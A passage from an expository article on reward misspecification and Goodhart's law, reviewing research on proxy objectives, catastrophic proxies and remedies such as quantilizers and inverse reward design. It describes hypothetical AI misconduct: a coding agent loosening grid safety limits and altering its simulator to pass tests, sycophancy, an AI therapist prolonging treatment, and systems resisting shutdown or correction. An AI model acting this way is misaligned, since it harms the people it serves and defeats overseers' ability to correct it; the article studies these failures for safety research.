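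A general reminder in the prompt to consider what the person was looking for made results worse. The rate fell from 65% without the reminder to 45% with it, apparently because the model treated the reminder as permission to offer more help.

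## Does every omission lead to disaster?

A padded legal answer or an undocumented piece of code does limited harm, because someone can discard it and try again. Some researchers expect the same kind of mismatch to cause a catastrophe once AI systems become powerful enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out this view in a well-known essay, *Value is Fragile* (2009).

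Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. The essay imagines minds that share nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it for ever.
- A mind that values feelings, but not what the feelings are about, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
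- A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.

Each of these minds optimises a subset proxy that leaves out one feature. Yudkowsky says that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not all of them: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". He writes in another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, that losing any one of sympathy, boredom and consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value.

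Adding those three to an objective would be harder than it sounds. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, for example, so a rule against repetition would need many exceptions, and the designer could easily forget some.

The imagined minds make it plausible that a world could lack one thing and be nearly worthless by human standards, but they don't show that a real AI system would produce such a world. Yudkowsky relies on a long series of earlier blog posts to support that claim.

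### The argument in four premises

The full argument needs four premises:

1. Every objective that people specify misses something they care about.
2. Strong optimisation pushes whatever is missing to an extreme.
3. Those extremes are disastrous.
4. Future AI systems will optimise that strongly.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson use the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the claim that virtually any goal, if pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They ask which formal models could help to assess it. The law is conditional, so someone could accept it and still deny that any system will pursue a goal that far.

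If the premises cover every omission, the argument fails. Yudkowsky concedes that some omissions are survivable, and in Neth's example with *x* + 2*y*, sacrificing the omitted feature gave the best possible result. A more defensible version is that some omissions are disastrous and nobody can be sure a given proxy avoids them. How worrying that is depends on how likely such omissions are and what happens when a system acts on a proxy that has one.

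### A learned reward may leave nothing out entirely

People can't write down everything they care about, but a modern reward is learned rather than written out as a list. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, omitted features have no influence on the proxy. A reward model, by contrast, scores the whole answer, and it usually starts as a language model trained on a lot of text about things like broken vases and missed connections, so its score probably responds at least slightly to most of the features people mention.

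According to this reply, a learned reward is inaccurate but does not ignore whole features. If so, the premise that every objective misses something is false in the sense the argument needs, and the theorem that optimisation drives unmentioned features to their minimum no longer applies.

A reward learned from broad data can still go badly wrong if it rewards things that people value only as steps towards something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that can't tell the difference will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

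They use a world of three states to show how much damage this can do. The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, which earns nothing. There it can either stay or try to reach the *instrumental goal*. Each attempt reduces its reward by 1 and succeeds with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, it can either stay or move to the *terminal goal*, where it earns a large reward *M* before returning to the common state.

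Let *M* be 100 and ε be 1/98. Suppose that the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of *M*/20, or 5:

| | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

One trip round takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state, so a reward of 100 per trip averages about 1 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects the mistaken reward of 5 at every step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there and earn the lowest possible true average reward. A mistaken reward of just over 1, about a hundredth of *M*, would have the same effect.

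The danger arises because the agent can't return often to the state with the high reward, but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only because of where it leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this three-state world, any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends produces the worst result if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

The mistake can get into a learned reward when people compare two short clips of behaviour, because they tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. The usual fitting method assumes that they count only the reward within each clip, so it treats the promise of later reward as reward already earned. In one idealised case, where each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the method learns the value of being in each state instead of the reward, even with unlimited data.

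Earlier research found this behaviour in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Agents trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge to wash for a minute, then for longer. An AI therapist that earned reward for each short success might repeat the one-minute exercise for ever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

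They note that being stuck on a ladder isn't a catastrophe, and the "severe" misalignment they prove is only the worst outcome in a world with three states. But the proof shows that a proxy can fail badly even when it leaves nothing out.

Someone could also make the reverse mistake and treat an end as a mere means. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader compares human values to the 8,000-part scoring function of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who knew the aim was to win at chess could work out suitable parts again. Another reader replies that if Deep Blue had enjoyed those parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it. Boredom may have evolved because exploring was useful, but people now want variety even when it serves no further purpose.

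### Proxies that pass almost any test

A learned proxy may agree with the full objective almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues ask how close the agreement must be to rule out disaster. In their model, researchers deploy an agent if its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and the agent then optimises the world with increasing power. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if expected human value falls to the lowest level any state offers as that power grows without limit, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

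Their simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches as two trains approach:

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values match human values in three settings out of four, but the fourth is the one it likes best. One of the optimisers they describe, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each setting's probability by e^(*k* × value) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where *k* is the optimising power. If all four settings start out equally likely, expected human value changes as follows:

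| Power *k* | Optimising human values | Optimising the agent's values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Cross and colleagues prove that if no state has the perfect value of 1, a single wrong value is always enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. They can exclude every such proxy only by requiring agreement in every state. If each state is a setting of thirty two-way switches, there are about 1.07 billion states, and someone who checked a million at random would have about a 0.1% chance of testing the one the agent has wrong.

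The result is milder if some states are perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then undervalue all of them as well as overvalue the worst state, because otherwise the agent might choose a perfect one. If 10 states in 100 are perfect, and human values take at least three different levels, a test that allows the proxy to disagree with human values in fewer than 11 states excludes every catastrophic proxy. It would still admit a proxy that rates the worst state exactly as highly as the perfect ones. That proxy isn't catastrophic under the definition, because some optimisers would choose a perfect state, but others would choose the worst.

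### A thin spike

Cross and colleagues consider a test that compares a proxy's value for a randomly sampled state with the human value. The proxy passes if the probability that the two differ by more than α is below β. They prove that, in a world that varies continuously, some catastrophic proxy passes this test for every human value function and every positive α and β, however small.

The proof starts with the human value function and adds a thin spike at the worst state, giving that state the highest score. Suppose the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, and its human value equals that number. A proxy could give 0 a score of 1, drop to 0 within the first millionth of the range, and then stay within 0.01 of the true value everywhere else. Someone who tested 1,000 random states would have a 99.9% chance of finding no error larger than 0.01. Unlimited optimisation of this proxy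 would still lead to 0, the worst state.

Researchers would prevent this by testing the worst state, if they knew which one it was. But a spike could then occur at a neighbouring state that is almost as bad.

The spike's narrowness also protects people from a weak optimiser. If an optimiser drew 1,000 random states and kept the highest-scoring one, it would have at most a 0.1% chance of landing on the spike, the same odds as the tester. A more capable system might instead work out where its score was highest and go there directly.

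### The right features at the wrong rates

Cross and colleagues also consider the possibility that researchers could guarantee that the agent cares about everything people care about, even if they couldn't get the weights right. Their tradeoff proxies rise whenever any feature rises and the others stay the same, as human value does.

If the set of feasible outcomes is bounded, such a proxy always leads to an outcome where no feature can improve without another getting worse. These outcomes form the Pareto frontier. By the theorem, some tradeoff proxy brings expected human value to η or below under every method of optimisation if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value of η or less. How bad the result can get therefore depends on the lowest human value on the frontier.

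Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients cost more, so raising satisfaction means serving fewer meals. At one end of the frontier between the two, the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is as low as it can get. At least one proxy that rewards both meals and satisfaction ranks that outcome first.

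In the recommender example, the full objective could reach 20, but optimising the proxy that left out diversity and well-being brought it only to 14.14. Optimising a proxy that includes all four features, but values revenue 100 times as highly as each of the others, brings it to about 10.3. Including every feature therefore doesn't guarantee a better result than leaving two out.

Optimising a tradeoff proxy does limit how bad the outcome can be, however. If no feature can fall below zero, the worst point on the recommender's frontier has a value of 10, whereas the worst feasible outcome has a value of 0. Optimising a tradeoff proxy would not leave all four features at zero, because all four could improve at once. Cross and colleagues show that it can lead to the worst outcome only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, such as a rhombus with a suitable corner.

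### Would training find such a proxy?

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict.

This reply disputes the premise that strong optimisation pushes whatever is missing to an extreme. The proxy that a trained network learns might score highest in a reasonable state, in which case an optimiser would do well by human standards. Some research suggests that trained networks favour simple functions, and a simple function seems unlikely to have a sharp peak at the worst state of the world. However, Cross and colleagues point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Choosing a different language can make any given proxy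 look as probable or improbable as one likes, so estimating its probability requires knowing which language describes real training.

The failures in language models so far have mostly been unlike the spike. Models trained too hard on a reward pad their answers, flatter people or satisfy a test without doing the work. These behaviours exaggerate things that raters or tests do reward, so they come from natural proxies and are often bad but not the worst possible outcome. But they arose under limited optimisation, and a proxy that fails mildly at that level might fail differently with more optimisation.

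The theorems show that a proxy can be unsafe even if it agrees with people on nearly everything anyone has checked. They don't establish how often such a proxy is dangerous, which could be one case in three or one in a billion.

### How much people can lose

Neth pointed out that value may have a lowest possible level. If it does, losses can't be unlimited, which casts doubt on the premise that the extremes are disastrous. But all of the theorems by Cross and colleagues already assume that value is bounded, and a lower bound doesn't prevent value from falling all the way to it.

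Whether a risk is worth taking depends heavily on where the floor lies. Suppose the world's current value is 0.6, a good AI system would raise it to 0.9, and a catastrophe would reduce it to 0. On average, deploying the system is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is below one in three. If the present is worth 0.98 and the good outcome 0.99, the limit is about 1%. With no floor, even a very small probability of catastrophe could outweigh the gain, because the loss could always be larger. So the reply weakens arguments that treat any risk as unacceptable, but it offers little comfort if the floor is human extinction.

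Many features could be omitted with little damage, even if the system pushed them to extremes. A restaurant agent that ignored the colour of the napkins might buy the ugliest ones available, and most customers would still come back. The premise that an omission leads to disaster is plausible for features like safety or consciousness, but false for many others.

### What strong optimisation requires

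In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues try to show that nearly all proxies are bad when a sufficiently capable agent optimises them, rather than just that a bad proxy exists. Their results concern *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. A reward for curing cancer is an example.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the value of the best policy chosen with no information about the world or about what people want. An untrained robot, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the value that results when a fully informed agent maximises an arbitrary reward. A superintelligent robot doing that might rearrange the whole world, so this baseline is normally much lower. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold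 between the two.

Their main theorem gives the least amount of information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))]

Here *t* is the threshold, *b* is slightly above the lower baseline, and *p* is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The value of *p* matters because naming one safe outcome isn't enough if circumstances make it impossible. The proxy must then rank alternatives correctly too, and roughly 1/*p* alternatives may be necessary.

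If *t* is 0.5, *b* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so a designer would need over 4,000 times the 550,000 comparisons that Luo and colleagues analysed. Marklund and colleagues' estimate for a coding agent is far higher, because they think describing one outcome might take terabytes.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

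- The agent understands its environment and fully maximises a fixed reward.
- What people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable.
- The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

The last condition is unrealistic, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes form known groups. The agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the probability of reaching a group. They argue that this probability could be as small as before, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances.

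Much of the argument depends on that claim. Suppose there is one broad group of safe outcomes, such as "the electricity grid keeps running much as it does today", which a capable agent can nearly always reach. Then *p* is close to 1, and the bound in the example falls from 2.3 billion bits to about two. The theorem would no longer show that a safe reward is hard to specify, though this wouldn't prove that it is easy. Language models also learn from far more than 2.3 billion bits of text, some of which describes what people want, though nobody knows how much of that information reaches the reward.

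If the conditions do hold, the agent's competence is what makes it dangerous. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. An agent that acts at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A highly capable agent finds that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. It loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. These changes improve the measured results but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

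Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy beats the harmless baseline if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount, however little information the designer supplies. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Like the results on catastrophic proxies, it is an existence proof and doesn't specify the right amount.

### People can intervene

The remaining reply is to dispute the premise that future systems will optimise strongly enough for disaster. People watch what a system does and can change its objective or switch it off. For example, OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. The provider of the imagined AI therapist would presumably notice that no patient got better, and could then patch the reward.

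Marklund and colleagues don't think patching is enough, because there are too many possible failures to list in advance. But people don't have to list them all if each one appears gradually and does limited harm before someone corrects it. This argument doesn't hold if a serious failure is sudden or hidden, or if the system can prevent the correction. Cross and colleagues fear a runaway process that begins without warning.

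Maier and colleagues argue that strongly optimising a misspecified goal leads to a loss of control. Their argument assumes *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for many different goals. If this holds, a system with a bad proxy would have a reason to resist the people trying to fix it, whatever the proxy was.

An accidental reward might even lead a system to resist shutdown. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues suppose that people want a system to shut down, and that its learned reward gives it some credit for each step towards shutdown. The system could then collect more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

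A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that relentless optimisation of an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but only if a single agent had an overwhelming and lasting advantage over everyone else. Competition would stop any one proxy from determining the whole future, but it might not protect what people value if all the competitors' proxies neglected the same things.

Present systems don't fit the theorems' assumptions about an optimiser very well. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly maximising any reward while people use it, although it might behave as if it were. They leave the question of when such a model is safe to future research.

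## What the remedies assume about unmeasured features

A traveller who remembers the suitcase can add it to the request, but remedies for misspecification also have to deal with features that nobody can measure or that nobody has thought of. Some remedies add more features to the objective. Others restrict what a system may change, limit how hard it optimises, have it treat its objective as uncertain, or test it on requirements it hasn't seen. All of them require some information about the missing features, though what they require varies a lot.

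### Adding more features to the reward

A multi-objective reward model scores an answer separately on qualities such as accuracy and brevity, then combines the scores. Wang and colleagues describe datasets that rate each answer on several qualities, and reward models that learn how to weight those ratings. Process reward models also give separate scores, one for each step of reasoning, so a correct guess backed by an invented derivation gets a lower score.

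The experiment by Luo and colleagues is some evidence that having many adjustable scores helps, since five examples of a quality were enough to fit useful weights. But whoever supplied the examples had to know that the quality existed.

*Rubrics* are lists of written criteria, often specific to one prompt. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *s*ₖ is 1 when an answer meets it and 0 otherwise, a common form of the reward is

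*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

If a rubric gives three criteria weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and last earns 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as a rubric with only one criterion. Rubrics can therefore extend reinforcement learning to questions with no single correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports research in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

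A rubric can also make answers worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training changed the quality scores as follows:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
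| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Criteria for including something in an answer accounted for 90.2% of the rubric's weight. The share of these that the model met rose from 27.6% before training to 42.5% afterwards because it wrote longer answers with more claims. It did worse on the criteria for avoiding something.

A more accurate judge wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself, and finds that stronger judges reduce the errors but leave the gaps. Rubrics can miss even well-known features, such as conciseness and accuracy.

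*Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model has no fixed rubric to exploit. To measure hacking, it compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family and counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This comparison can reveal a lenient judge, but it can't reveal a missing criterion because both judges use the same list, and dropout can't add one.

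Other methods try to repair the list of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Either might add a criterion that the original author forgot, provided that some part of the process can detect that the bad answers are bad.

### Discovering what a reward favours

Developers could also examine a reward to see what it encourages. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a tool for this called Obj-Disco. It uses copies of a model saved at different points in training, and builds a list of objectives in ordinary language:

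1. It finds prompts where the objectives already on the list explain the reward worst.
2. A language model reads the answers that successive copies gave to those prompts, and proposes trends such as "increase response length".
3. Obj-Disco picks the proposal that most improves the explanation of the reward. It adds this to the list if other models can score it consistently from the description, and if the scores follow a predictable trend over training.
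4. It repeats the process with the remaining unexplained part of the reward.

Chen and colleagues then trained new models on the discovered objectives alone. These models consistently earned more than 90% as much of the original reward as models trained directly on it.

In one trial on an open reward model intended to make chatbots helpful, Obj-Disco found that the model rewarded specific practical advice (with a weight of 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials, compared with 44.1% for a hand-written list of 15 possible objectives and none for a simpler method that prompted a language model to describe one random sample of answers.

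An auditor who ran Obj-Disco once would therefore have had about a 41% chance of missing the problem. A list of objectives could also explain most of a reward and still omit a serious objective with a small weight, such as permissiveness, which had a weight of 0.08. The examples Obj-Disco gives to illustrate each objective were only moderately clear to people, who picked the right description from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

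Obj-Disco lists what a reward favours, but a subset proxy does harm because it omits features people care about. An omitted feature can still appear on the list if it changes steadily as the reward rises. In the recommender example, diversity falls as the proxy improves, so a similar tool might report "show less varied content". But the language model that reads the answers has to detect the change, and someone has to recognise that it matters.

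### Holding everything else still

If a system sacrifices features that its objective leaves out, an obvious response is to forbid it to change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in their Proposition 2 that this works in their model. Let *z*ⱼ stand for all the mentioned features and *z*ₖ⁽⁰⁾ for the starting values of all the unmentioned ones. The proxy is the full objective with the unmentioned features fixed at those values:

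*P*(*z*ⱼ) = *U*(*z*ⱼ, *z*ₖ⁽⁰⁾)

As long as the unmentioned features don't change, *P* and *U* are equal, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 6 brings *U* to 19.5, close to the best possible value of 20.

The system must identify every unmentioned feature and keep it constant, but it doesn't need to estimate how much people value each one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this requirement is difficult to meet when the set of features is large and unknown.

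*Impact penalties* are meant to avoid relying on a list of features by limiting how much an agent changes the world as a whole. Armstrong and Levinstein, for example, proposed penalising an agent for making the world differ from how it would have been if the agent had never existed. But a robot that carries a box across a room moves a huge number of air molecules, and breaking a vase adds little to that total. To penalise the broken vase more than the moving air, the measure of impact must reflect which kinds of change people care about. A general penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as curing a disease.

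### Revising the proxy often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider people who replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. According to their Proposition 3, if the system may waste resources, people can guarantee nothing better than zero gain, which they get by switching it off immediately. Otherwise, the system could destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacts.

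The remedies assume an efficient system, meaning one that reduces a feature missing from the proxy only as much as it must to increase the proxy. The proxy recommended in Theorem 3 consists of the features with the highest sensitivity, which are those that add the most value per unit of budget. Close enough to the starting point, any increase in this proxy also increases the full objective.

At the recommender's starting point of (2, 2, 6, 6), the sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.083 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original proxy was the right one at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the optimisation should stop.

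Proposition 4 joins many such steps together. Suppose people review the proxy every δ units of time, and the system changes the world at a speed below ε. The outcome then moves less than ε × δ between reviews, and the theorem must hold over that distance. If the theorem holds within 0.5 of the current outcome and the system moves 0.1 a day, people have to review the proxy every five days. A system 100 times as fast would require a review every 72 minutes. People must also still be able to change the proxy, so the system can't resist correction.

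This procedure guarantees improvement but may not reach the best outcome. Suppose a proxy can include only two features, and the recommender reaches (7, 4.12, 4.12, 4.12), where *U* is 19.37. The last three features are equally sensitive, so the theorem no longer guarantees further improvement.

Proposition 5 avoids this problem by also holding unmentioned features fixed. The proxy consists of the most sensitive and least sensitive features, so the system moves resources from the least sensitive to the most sensitive. In this example, trading revenue for engagement quality would raise *U* to 19.74, and repeating the process with other pairs leads towards the best possible outcome.

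Neth objects that people use a proxy because some things are hard to measure, yet this method requires them to measure those things. Different features become important in different circumstances, so people must in principle be able to measure all of them. To find the sensitivities, they must know how much each feature adds to the full objective. Proposition 5 also requires them to prevent changes in features that they may be unable to observe.

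Neth's objection is convincing against the guarantees but, as Neth accepts, leaves room for imperfect revisions. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o without calculating any sensitivities, but it first had to notice a problem that its tests had missed and its users had already encountered.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a rule that requires less knowledge. People start with the best proxy they can build and watch whether the full objective rises or falls. If it starts to fall, they stop, try to build a better proxy and begin again. They don't have to measure any feature, as long as they can reliably tell whether things are improving overall.

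This sense can be wrong. The trial users of GPT-4o liked a version that was worse for them, so OpenAI would have continued under the rule. The sense can also come too late, because some effects take years to appear. Neth adds that a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster, in which case stopping the system might remove something that was helping. The rule also doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the full objective might fall from the start.

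Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stopping rule that relies on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest are at most θ apart, and a change in behaviour is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The change is certain to raise the true reward if

φ < 90° − θ

Early in training, a system can often move almost straight towards a higher proxy score. Later it reaches the limits of what is possible and has to move along them, so φ grows. If θ is 30°, training should stop when φ reaches 60°. Stopping there may give up some improvement, because the real angle between the rewards could be smaller than 30°.

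The rule doesn't require a list of the missing features, but it does require an upper bound on the angle they could create between the true reward and the proxy. A feature that nobody knows about could make the actual angle larger than that bound.

Wang and colleagues describe other warning signs that developers can monitor automatically, including the reward model's uncertainty. These signs are useful when training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, but less useful when a feature is missing, because the model's uncertainty may be low even for an answer whose main fault it never learned to detect.

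### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise a system for departing from a trusted reference policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which can stay small even when the system produces very rare outputs with very high scores. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared proportional change in how often each combination of situation and action occurs.

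This penalty makes use of the correlation *r* between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. If *G*ₚ and *G*ᵤ are the gains in the proxy and the true reward, each measured in its own standard deviations, then

*G*ᵤ ≥ (*G*ₚ − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

Suppose *r* is 0.71, as in the earlier example with four features, and the proxy gains one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.5, the true reward must gain at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.59 standard deviations.

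χ² divergence differs most clearly from KL divergence when errors are rare. In the earlier case, where training made enormous scoring errors much more frequent, the KL divergence was only about 0.00015 but the χ² divergence was about 100, so even a weak χ² penalty would discourage the change. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in settings that included the chatbot.

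The guarantee covers unmeasured features, because the true reward can depend on anything. But knowing *r* requires knowing the true reward of ordinary behaviour. Developers could estimate it from careful human judgements, though the estimate would omit whatever the judges overlooked.

*Quantilizers* need no such estimate. Taylor (2016), who proposed them in *Quantilizers*, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. A quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative:

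expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / *q*

If the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions cause it.

Wahi's example with five possible outputs shows what this does to quality:

| Share of outputs kept | Outputs it can choose | Average true reward |
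|---|---|---|
| 100% | a to e | 0.31 |
| 20% | c, d, e | 0.79 |
| 4% | d, e | 0.36 |
| 0.5% | e | 0.10 |

Keeping the top 20% works very well because most of that group is c, the best output. But someone choosing 20% in advance would need some idea of where the proxy stops being reliable.

The bound is useful only if harmful actions are rare enough in the base distribution. If people already do something harmful one time in ten, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 could do it every time. The bound is weaker still if the quantilizer chooses each action in a plan separately. With *q* at 0.01 for each of three steps, a particular plan could become a million times as likely as it is in the base distribution.

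The case for quantilizers rests mainly on this proof. Best-of-*n* sampling obeys the same bound with *n* in place of 1/*q*, since an option is at most *n* times as likely to appear in *n* draws as in one. The experiments by Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that the cost bound may not be enough in practice, because their gold score eventually fell as *n* grew even though the bound held throughout.

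### Treating the stated objective as evidence

The methods so far take the proxy as given and try to limit the damage. A system could also ask why its designer chose that proxy. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a proxy because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. For a possible true objective *U*, the probability of choosing proxy *P* is proportional to

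e^(β × *U*(behaviour that *P* produces in the training environment))

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer which objectives would explain the proxy.

The experiment in "Inverse Reward Design" used a simulated robot that had to reach a target over different kinds of terrain. The designer's environment contained grass and dirt but no lava, so the reward included no penalty for lava. A robot that took this reward literally would drive through lava if that was shorter. A robot using inverse reward design inferred that the designer would have chosen the same reward whether lava was harmless or terrible. It therefore remained uncertain about lava, planned for the unfavourable possibilities and usually went round it.

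In the same way, a traveller who has only seen flights that include a suitcase has no reason to mention one. An assistant that accounted for this wouldn't infer that the traveller was happy to leave the suitcase at home.

This can work even if the designer never thought of the missing feature, but the system has to detect that something in the new situation is different. It also needs information about which situations the designer had in mind. If those had included lava, the robot would have inferred from the missing penalty that lava was harmless, even if the designer had forgotten to include one. A cautious robot could also become useless if it encountered many new things that were harmless.

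How people have arranged their surroundings can also be evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an intact vase in a room where people have been walking. If nobody cared about the vase, someone would probably have knocked it over. The paper's method simulates how people with different preferences would have behaved in the past, and favours the preferences that make the present state likely.

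In one simulated room, a robot was rewarded only for reaching a door, and a vase stood in the way. The robot inferred from the intact vase that people had been avoiding it, and went around it. In another room, the vase stood where people had no reason to walk, so the fact that it was intact gave no evidence of their preferences, and the method failed to protect it.

The method can therefore find preferences that nobody has stated, if people have had to act on them. It needs an accurate model of how the world works and of what people could have done. Both methods must also assume something about how rationally people choose, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

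### Testing on requirements kept out of training

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua propose replacing one proxy with a large collection of them. Each has a loss function that measures failure, a distribution of examples and a threshold, τ, for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations. The aim is to minimise

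Pr(average loss on a randomly chosen proxy > τ)

Once the car imitates people well enough, closer imitation brings no further reward, so it can't make up for extra collisions. Hazards also have their own proxy, so they still matter even though they are rare on ordinary roads.

Developers keep some proxies out of training and use them to test the finished system. Unlike an ordinary test, which uses new examples of the same requirements, this tests the system on new requirements, so it could reveal that the system has learned only what its training proxies measured.

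Their Theorem 4 gives the size of one such test. Suppose that all losses are between 0 and 1, and developers draw 120 new requirements at random and test the system on 35 fresh examples of each. If the system's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120 tests. This holds however the system was trained, but developers must finalise it before the test. If they use the results to improve it, they need new requirements to test it again.

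Measuring the exact gap between training requirements and the wider population takes more work. A simple method needs about 3,500 new requirements to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, halving the permitted error requires about four times as many.

The paper also describes a way to train on the collection, called proxy-boosting. It trains one model after another, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models met poorly, and then picks one of the models at random for each task. The theorem assumes that some single model can meet every requirement by a margin, and that every round of training gets close to the best possible result. For 100 requirements and a margin of 0.1, about 24,000 rounds are enough under the theorem, with 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the paper is theoretical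 and doesn't test the method on a real system.

The boosting guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must learn from before it will probably satisfy new ones.

All the guarantees also depend on the collection of requirements that developers draw from. A thousand similar requirements could leave an important feature untested. An AI system could suggest more, but it might miss the same features as the system under test. And if 5% of requirements may fail, the most important one could be among them.

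### A feature that nobody has thought of

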